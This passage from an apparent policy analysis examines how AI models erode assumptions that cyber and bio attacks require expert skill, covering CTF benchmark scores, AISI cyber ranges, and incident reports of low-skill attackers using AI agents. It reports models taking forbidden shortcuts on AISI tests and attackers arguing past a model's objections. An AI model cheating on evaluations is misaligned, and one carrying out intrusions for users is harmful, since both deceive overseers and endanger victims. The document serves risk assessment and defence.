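According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's predictions. They said that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI increased success fivefold, they would associate that with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is the closest the field has to a stated condition for changing the assessment, but it records forecasters' opinions and doesn't require anyone to act.

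No trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The AI company Reflection ran a much smaller one before releasing its model Beam. Novices wrote a plan for a hypothetical exercise with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available, and assessors marked the plans against 14 indicators (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection said the study was not statistically significant and did not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or access to materials. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

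Reflection's baseline was a rival AI model, whereas the earlier studies used the internet. A rival model is a suitable baseline for a company deciding whether its own release increases the risk. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can correctly report a small difference while the total help available to novices keeps growing without any study measuring it.

Automation may eventually make trials of novices' manual skill less relevant. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request needs much less practical skill than before. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved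 only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system. However, an assessor who treats a lack of manual skill as a barrier now has to consider whether a person or a machine would carry out the experiment.

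## Capture-the-flag results as a measure of hacking skill

To find out whether AI helps novices in biology, researchers had to study them in a laboratory for eight weeks. Evaluators in computer security usually give an AI model hacking exercises to do without a human user and record how often it succeeds. The exercises are easy to repeat and evaluators know roughly how hard people find them, so the scores form a dated record of what AI tools can do. An assessor who called an attack unlikely because it takes an expert could check that premise against the record, but only if a high score for a model working alone means that its users can do more too.

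### How a CTF task works as a test

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the organisers build a practice system with a weakness and hide a string of characters, called the flag, inside it. A solver who exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it as proof. A program checks the submitted flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work, and evaluators can give the same task to people and models.

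A score shows a level of skill only if the reader knows how hard the tasks are for people. Some evaluators judge difficulty by whether a task came from a competition for high-school students, university students or professionals, but this is a rough guide. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) judged that a task with the top difficulty rating in a university-level collection was about as hard as a professional task that took the first team to solve it 45 minutes.

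Cybench took 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions and rated each by its first solve time, the time the first human team took to capture the flag. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are real results rather than a designer's opinion, but they record the fastest team in a competition, so most professionals would need longer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, rates tasks by the years of experience they require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, groups tasks into levels for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts. An apprentice-level task needs less than a year's experience, and an expert-level task typically needs more than ten. Officials can easily understand this scale, but somebody has to judge how much experience each task needs. AISI also assigns each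 task a length, which is the time an expert would take to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Attempts and token budgets

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the solver captures the flag, usually averaged over a set of tasks. The rate depends on how many attempts the evaluators allow and how they count them. GPT-4o solved 5 of the 40 Cybench tasks with one attempt at each, and 7 when Zhang and colleagues gave it three attempts and counted the best.

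The gap can be much wider. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on ten multi-stage scenarios. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent, but the model solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Nine out of ten is the more relevant figure when nobody is watching the target, because the attacker can keep trying, while the average is a better guide when a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

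A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt, and therefore how long it can work. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares models over time, and up to 100 million in its longest exercises. Cybench set far tighter limits, allowing 15 steps per attempt.

Most CTF tasks give no credit for partial work. When Zhang and colleagues broke the Cybench tasks into smaller questions, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8 per cent of them, but it captured only 10 per cent of the flags without the questions to guide it. Biologists found a similar gap between getting many steps of a procedure right and finishing it.

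### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

The table lists the main published scores chronologically; those from before 2026 are now outdated. The two 2025 scores for OpenAI's models come from Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, the April 2026 score from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the September 2026 score from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

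| Date | Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AISI, apprentice-level tasks | Best at the time | Just over 10% |
| August 2024 | Cybench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% |
| August 2025 | CTF exercise reported by OpenAI | GPT-5 | 27% |
| November 2025 | CTF exercise reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% |
| December 2025 | AISI, apprentice-level tasks | Best models, on average | 50% |
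| April 2026 | AISI, expert-level tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 73% |
| May 2026 | AISI, six tasks of eight hours or more | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |
| September 2026 | ExploitBench (writing attacks for known flaws) | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |

In August 2024, no model working unguided solved a Cybench task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later Claude Mythos Preview completed them in nearly three-quarters of its attempts.

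The rows come from different tests, so it is safest to compare only those that share one. OpenAI's reported score rose 49 percentage points in three months. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for concern was the models' ability to work for long periods, but that a defended system would catch such attacks "pretty easily". AISI's rows also reflect different token limits, which the table does not show. In April 2026 AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens on practitioner- and expert-level tasks, twenty times its limit for the easier levels.

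To get a single trend from its results, AISI estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months.

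With that revision, the forecast annual growth in the time horizon rises from 2.8-fold, for a doubling every eight months, to 5.9-fold, for a doubling every 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, models would reach 16-hour tasks in a little over two years instead of about four. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI replaced its first estimate after three months, a much shorter life than that of the 18-month doubling in computing power, which cryptographers could plan around for decades.

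The faster rate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months. The estimate is least certain for the longest tasks, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for them.

### Saturated tests

Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of those tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task in the collection would take an expert 12 hours, so the collection is saturated, meaning AISI cannot use it to distinguish a model that can manage 12 hours of work from one that can manage 50. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can still compare models, and accepts that the results understate what they can do.

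Irregular's single-skill tasks are nearly saturated too, except for those on evasion. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Evasion normally means avoiding detection, which matters a great deal on a defended network.

A model can also get a perfect score because it has already seen the answers. OpenAI worried about this after GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that repeats OpenAI's figures, gives the model's score on the new version as 39.0 per cent. Memory may explain some of the 61-point difference, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the sample is small.

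Zhang and colleagues report that a Claude 3 model beat the median human score in the 2022 finals of a student competition but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. If the model was repeating solutions from its training data in the 2022 finals, its score does not show that it could find a new flaw. Such a model could still help an attacker, since many organisations are slow to fix well-known flaws.

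### Practice networks

A CTF task usually tests one skill, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. Evaluators have therefore turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research.

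AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the latest results on 1 December.

| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
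| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI built the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted weak route, so the models had to discover their own way in. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

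*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attempts had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. An amateur, the lowest level on RAND's scale of attackers, has several days and $1,000 to spend, so GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attempt is well within an amateur's means. But RAND's amateur starts with no access to the target, and the models in this test had a head start.

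Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the head start came from a configuration mistake, which gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be able to do more than this range required. That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, but the results could overstate how well they would do against defended companies, because a security team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours.

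AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy when it published, so nobody can yet compare them on that range with Anthropic's Claude Fable or Google's Gemini 4 models.

### Tests on real software

Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on software and hardware that people use, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In the process, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including some in a widely used database system and in mobile devices. Irregular is reporting these flaws to the makers.

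| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions matched the models' results poorly below the Elite level. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. In 2024, by contrast, first solve times separated the Cybench tasks that models could do from those they could not. AISI also notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. So an assessor cannot assume that a model at "expert level" can do everything a less experienced person can.

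Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own tests led it to a different view. In August it had said it could not rule out that the model had reached its highest level of cyber capability, and in September it decided that the model had, partly because experts had seen the model break through the protections of a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets, and evaluators have no common definition of "hardened".

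### From a model's score to a threat

A model scores too low when the evaluator gives it poor tools or instructions. AISI spent two weeks improving the set-up around one leading model, and its success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best set-up, the model matched an earlier level of performance using about 13 per cent of the tokens. The same change can help one model and harm another. In Cybench, a more flexible way of entering commands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5 to 20 per cent and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5 to 10 per cent. An attacker who spends weeks on the set-up may therefore get more from a model than a hurried evaluator did.

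Cheating can make scores too high. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models took forbidden shortcuts in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of their runs on AISI's CTF tasks. Real attackers don't follow rules either, so a shortcut may still show some skill. But a shortcut that depends on a quirk of the test system would be no use against a company, and an evaluator who counts the captured flag would overrate the model.

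AISI also switched off the cyber safeguards on the models it tested on Zero Energy. The public versions refuse or limit much of this work, so those scores apply to an ordinary user only if the safeguards fail or the user has an equally capable model without them. The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, gives a rough estimate of when users could have such a model. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

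AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that this has broadly held. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new ranges, the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. If the gap stays the same, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. This is a rough extrapolation from a short record, but it gives assessors a date by which to revisit any assumption that depends on the safeguards of commercial models.

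### Studies of novices

A novice may fail at a task even when using a model that can solve it alone, as the biology trials showed. The main controlled study in computer security is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on CTF challenges. Those with AI did not do significantly better than those without, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

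Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models run commands themselves. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every one in under an hour. The earlier result alone would support an assumption that hacking still takes an expert, but the RAND researchers concluded that AI as of April 2026 had made offensive abilities much more widely available than the 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise.

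The conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the experiment, because no novices took part in the second round. Its best support is that a CTF task happens entirely on a computer, so an AI agent can do the work itself, whereas biology still requires someone to work by hand in a laboratory. To capture a flag, a novice may need to do little more than start the agent and describe the goal. To attack a real company, they would also have to choose a target, get past the model's safeguards and avoid being caught, none of which either study tested.

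RAND's trial, like the one in biology, was soon out of date. Within about three months of the last session, RAND had evidence that newer tools could do what the participants could not.

Other studies are less conclusive. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 without. AI use was associated with large gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less-skilled ones. This fits the suggestion from biology that trained people gain more from AI than novices do, but teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single learner with no experience of penetration testing and found signs that AI sped up their progress, but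 a study of one person cannot show how much they would have learned without it.

How people use the tools also affects how well a model's own score predicts their results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that many participants at an in-person competition meant to work alongside the AI but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. This would gain them little if the model's work were poor, but with a model that usually succeeds alone, a beginner who hands over everything could do about as well as the model, and its solo score would be a fair estimate of theirs.

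### Irregular's matrix

Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) is one published attempt to connect what a model can do with who might use it. The company sorts attackers by expertise and asks what each group could gain from greater skill, greater scale, or tools that others build with AI.

| Attacker | More expertise | More scale | Tools built by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Can do harm if given access | May learn that hacking is an option | Gets today's best capabilities |
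| Technical non-expert | Can run a whole attack | May learn that hacking is an option | Automated attack tool |
| Specialist, such as a crime group | Can attack hardened targets | More fraud and other cybercrime | Automated attack tool |
| Cybersecurity expert | Can run a long, covert campaign | Finds and ranks targets | Automated attack tool |
| State | Invents new kinds of attack | Many more campaigns at once | Automated attack tool |

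A further row covers AI models that act on their own, by improving or copying themselves.

The matrix makes it harder to treat "uplift" as a single quantity. RAND's trial measured uplift in the expertise column for people below expert level. A null result there would not show whether a crime group could run more frauds at once, or whether a specialist could use AI to build a tool that beginners then download, like Firesheep, which an ordinary programmer wrote. The tests on real software are more direct evidence of whether specialists could attack hardened targets.

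Irregular does not attach a test, a score or a date to any cell of its matrix, so assessors could not use it to settle a disagreement about whether the Zero Energy results show that a technical non-expert can now run a whole attack. One assessor might cite the 12 successes in 12 attempts, and another might cite the absence of a security team.

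## Attacks by people with little skill who used AI

Real attacks can show how a novice with an AI system fares against a company with its own staff and defences, which a practice network cannot. Since 2025, AI developers, cloud providers and security firms have published accounts of many attacks that involved AI. In a few of them, the attacker apparently could not have done the work unaided. These cases are the most direct evidence that a skill assumption has failed. But investigators seldom meet the attacker, so they have to judge skill from the files, code and mistakes they find.

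### An extortion campaign and 600 firewalls

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and demand payment. Within about a month, the agent looked for ways into networks, broke in, took data and wrote ransom notes asking for up to $500,000. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as having "limited technical skills" and presents the case as a sign that a complex attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. Its summary of the case leaves out how Anthropic judged the attacker's skill and how many other organisations kept the attacker out, so on its own it is weak support for that conclusion.

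A later case is much better documented. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic entering an organisation's network, in more than 55 countries. Amazon's investigators set out their evidence in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post on the blog of AWS, the company's cloud division.

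They rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. They had unusually good evidence for this, because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and program code on a server that anyone could read. The code worked but broke in unusual conditions, and the attacker's notes recorded repeated failures. This person or group could run standard tools but could not fix an attack that went wrong or improvise when a network differed from the plan.

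The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help produce the plans and the software. AWS judged that the operation would once have required a larger and more skilled team. In several organisations the attacker went on to steal the complete database of login credentials. The firewalls' owners had left the administration pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in the firewalls themselves. Where organisations had installed their updates and closed unneeded services, the attacker mostly failed and moved on to easier targets. The attacker assessed the key systems in one confirmed victim's network as "well-protected".

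AWS pointed out that this much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team. An investigator who found only the software could have greatly overestimated the attacker's skill.

### Anthropic's and Google's reports of September 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic was making the general claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", a heading in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The most telling example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist used Claude to write software and to manage AI agents that examined the targets. Of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 and copied between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and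 members. The hacktivist also built a search service for looking up people connected with the targeted movement.

Anthropic makes a good case that one person did what used to take a team. It is less clear whether that person lacked skill. The company writes of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, but it gives no estimate of what this person could do without AI. The campaign also used a website flaw that nobody had documented before. Claude helped develop the attack on that flaw, and an outsider can't tell how much of the idea came from the model.

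The largest thefts in the report involved people with more of a track record. Anthropic suspected that several criminal groups were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money for it. One group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

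These were practised criminals, but Anthropic observed that the operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. The Common Criteria score an attacker's knowledge of the product separately from expertise, and here AI seems to have supplied much of that knowledge. Even with AI's help, one affiliate carelessly exposed the address of a server and the passwords to some of the operation's own tools. Another criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

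Google's case from the same month is harder to classify. On 8 September the company published an edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series on how attackers use AI. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had traced a theft of login credentials to an attacker who seemed to be after money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the operation in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the attacker stole thousands of credentials. The AI did the searching and fixed its own errors.

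Google compared the attack with the scale that larger, better-resourced groups usually reach, which is a comparison of resources, not skill. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) attributes the theft to TeamPCP, a group that writes its own malware and had been tampering with widely used software collections since March. ITPro and SiliconANGLE do not identify the attacker. If SecurityWeek is right, the attacker was not a beginner, and the case is evidence of speed. The accounts also mention no failed attempts, which makes the case hard to compare with the firewall case.

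### Existing skill and ordinary defences

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, had better evidence about skill than most investigators because it collected the logs that AI coding tools leave on attackers' computers. It could read what attackers had asked for and how they reacted when something broke. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI.

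One person in the logs showed little understanding of programming but got an AI system to build a tool for knocking websites offline. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that the tool could use. The model began to object only after delivering the basic tool, and the person then had to argue with it over every repair. A junior security tester had an AI system try around 1.9 million passwords against a website, but none worked. Skilled attackers achieved far more with AI. One of their toolkits ran whole intrusions unattended over several months and succeeded against a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

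Cisco Talos also rated skills separately, judging the operator of a bulk email scheme to be intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but novice to intermediate at writing software. AI made up for the operator's weaker programming skills. Many "low-skilled" attackers may likewise be competent at crime but poor at programming, and a threat model that gives each attacker a single skill level would misdescribe them.

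Google's findings also suggest that AI has made existing attackers faster more than it has created new ones. In its February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported "productivity gains" in the last quarter of 2025. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, the September edition described an incremental shift in which attackers added AI to methods they already used. Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets. The group has used stronger language at other times. In May it had written of a move towards "industrial-scale application", and ten weeks after the September edition it published another with the subtitle *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

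Anthropic used a strong heading but agrees that the attacks were of familiar kinds, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting devices whose owners had not installed updates. Ordinary precautions work against many such attacks, as the firewall case showed.

That reassurance has two weaknesses. First, an attacker who gives up on a well-maintained network can try another, so good defences protect a company without reducing the number of victims much. Second, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards, so its cases cannot show how ordinary defences would hold up against a beginner using a model that strong.

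### Weak targets that nobody had time to attack

Attackers can also do more harm without becoming more skilled, because they have never had time to attack everyone they could. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) illustrates this with the 2016 theft of data from the taxi company Uber. Two criminals paid a programmer to check a list of leaked logins, and more than 100,000 of them worked. The criminals ranked the affected organisations by the popularity of their websites and started with Uber. They had used only one other login by the time the police arrested them, so more than 99.99 per cent of the working logins went unused.

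AI agents ease this shortage of time. Cairn, a free program, directs AI models to pursue a goal set by its user. NorForge, a consultancy, found copies of Cairn that criminals had forgotten to protect, and could read the users' requests and the results. Sanabria reports that the users knew almost nothing about hacking. About 90 per cent of their attacks failed, but each target cost them only $4.17, or roughly $50 per successful break-in.

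Someone who hacks for money will attack a target if the chance of success multiplied by the expected takings is more than the cost of trying. At NorForge's prices, a company is worth attacking if a break-in would bring in more than about $50. An expert who spends a day on each target, values that day at $500 and succeeds one time in four would need to expect more than $2,000 from each success. A small shop whose data would fetch $300 was therefore not worth an expert's time but is now worth attacking for a Cairn user, even though the expert is about three times as likely to get in. The expert's figures are invented, and NorForge's probably leave out the criminals' own time, but the conclusion holds under fairly large changes to either.

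Anthropic also argues, in general terms, that AI lowers the cost of an attack without much changing the likely takings, so targets that were once marginal become worthwhile. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) applies this argument to businesses that had seemed too small to interest a capable attacker. Some attackers do not pay for the AI. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access to AI services.

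The most recent figures fit this account. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex, another free agent program, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. The FBI warned in November that some intrusions with Artex had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Sabin that such attacks cause a lot of suspicious activity and may be easier to detect, but that a thief may only need to finish before the defenders react.

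An assessor who called an attack unlikely may have meant that few people could do it, or that those who could wouldn't bother. AI that lets attackers run many attacks with little effort undermines the second reason even where the first still holds. Capture-the-flag (CTF) scores would not show this change, because they measure skill.

### Incident reports as a warning sign

Published cases may exaggerate the share of AI-assisted attackers who are beginners, because investigators can report only the attacks that somebody detected, and the best-documented attackers are often the careless ones. AWS and NorForge learned so much because the attackers had left their own servers open. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with AI agents and also left large gaps in his own security. A competent attacker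 who used AI just as heavily might leave nothing to study. AI companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic states that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it has found.

An AI company also sees mainly what happens on its own products. The firewall attacker used models from at least two providers, so no single provider's records would have held the whole operation. No provider sees what people do with a model on their own machines. Carrier Management (2026) describes research that found hundreds of openly reachable copies of open-source models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that the AI industry's safety discussions ignore this capacity, some of which criminals plainly use. Outside investigators are also missing cases now. Hultquist told Sabin that some incident-response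 firms were turning away work for lack of staff.

Judging an attacker's skill from the traces an attack leaves is also getting harder. Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who carried it out. Investigators have the same difficulty judging how skilled the attacker was, unless they have logs or notes like those Cisco Talos and AWS found. Because no incident has a control group, nobody can be sure what an attacker would have managed without AI.

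For the delay, the AWS dates come partly from Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026), and those for Palo Alto Networks, a security company that studied attacks with Cairn, from Sabin.

| Report | Events covered | Published | Age of the events by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on the 17 organisations | Early 2025 | August 2025 | Several months |
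| Google Threat Intelligence Group | October to December 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 6 weeks to 4½ months |
| AWS | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 2 to 40 days |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, on the six-hour theft | April to June 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 10 weeks to 5 months |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| Palo Alto Networks, on Cairn | August and September 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 6 weeks to 3½ months |

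AWS shows that a company can publish within days. Anthropic had gone ten months without a threat report of this kind, so some of its delay was due to scheduling. Nine months is a long delay because, at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of task that AI models can complete nearly quadruples in that time.

Incident reports can therefore disprove a skill assumption much more easily than they can support one. One well-evidenced case is enough to refute a claim that nobody without training could break in, while a year without such a case might mean only that nobody has noticed or published one yet. The assessor also needs to have written down which defences the assumption depends on. In February 2026, a company with an exposed administration page and a weak password should have raised its rating at once after reading AWS's report. A company with its updates installed and a second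 login step could fairly have taken the same report as support for keeping its rating, at least against the AI tools available that winter.

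## Robots: expertise as a barrier to controlling machines

Most of the attackers in those reports wanted data or money. An attacker who wants to make a machine move has traditionally needed to understand both the machine and the computer that runs it. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call this an implicit assumption behind the security of consumer robots and declare it obsolete. For industrial plants, a widely used series of standards makes the assumption explicit by describing the attacker each level of protection should stop.

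### Security levels defined by the attacker

The IEC 62443 series covers industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power networks. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013) is the part that sets requirements for each security level (SL). The table follows the wording in PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a reference page on industrial systems.

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
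|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 0 | No protection required | – | – | – | – |
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High |

Operators divide a plant into zones of equipment and the connections between them, and use a risk assessment to set a separate target level for each, as IEC explains on its website.

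Unlike the point systems for smart cards and cars, these levels sort deliberate attackers into only two grades of skill. An operator who chooses SL 2 assumes that nobody who understands industrial equipment will attack that zone on purpose. An AI system that explains the equipment to an ordinary hacker undermines that assumption. The hacker would then have the skills of an SL 3 attacker but the resources and motivation of an SL 2 attacker, and the definitions don't show which level the operator should choose.

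The definitions also have no date or review period, so operators cannot tell from them when to reconsider a level. The guide to the series from ISASecure, a certification programme, states that attackers' "means, resources, skills and motivation" have significantly increased over two decades. The levels are defined by these same four qualities. People can now do more with "generic skills" and "simple means", but the wording has not changed, so a zone that met SL 2 comfortably in 2013 may now face a much more capable SL 2 attacker.

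*62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), from the ISA Security Compliance Institute, the organisation behind that programme, advises against stopping at SL 1. That level covers only casual or coincidental misuse and assumes no deliberate attacker. The institute has an interest in stricter requirements because it certifies products against the standard, but its reasoning follows directly from the definition of SL 1.

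### Cybersecurity in the robot safety standard

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, did not mention cybersecurity in its 2011 edition. The February 2025 edition added a clause requiring a cyber threat assessment, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). Where the assessment finds that a threat could lead to a security risk, the clause also calls for secure communication interfaces, user authentication and encryption.

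Cybersecurity belongs in a safety standard partly because people's safety now depends more on software. The new edition has detailed rules for software that limits a robot's speed and where it can move, and Hartmann and colleagues see a possible shift away from physical stops. An intruder might be able to change a software limit over a network, but could not remove a steel stop that way.

This assessment is loosely linked to the IEC 62443 attackers. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an engineer from the chip company Analog Devices who sat on the committee explains that the standard points to a technical specification, IEC TS 63074, which in turn defers to IEC 62443. The engineer would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443. The part of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) for companies that install robots includes neither document among its binding references,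 so an installer can apparently comply without choosing a security level or naming an attacker.

The published contents of both parts list no clause on repeating the threat assessment, and Hartmann and colleagues mention no review interval in their account of the new requirement. The part for manufacturers does not apply to robots made before its publication on 4 February 2025, according to ISO, and neither part covers consumer products or service robots that the public can access. ISO's guidance on applying the installers' part, which the Analog Devices engineer expects to include more about cybersecurity, is still a committee draft.

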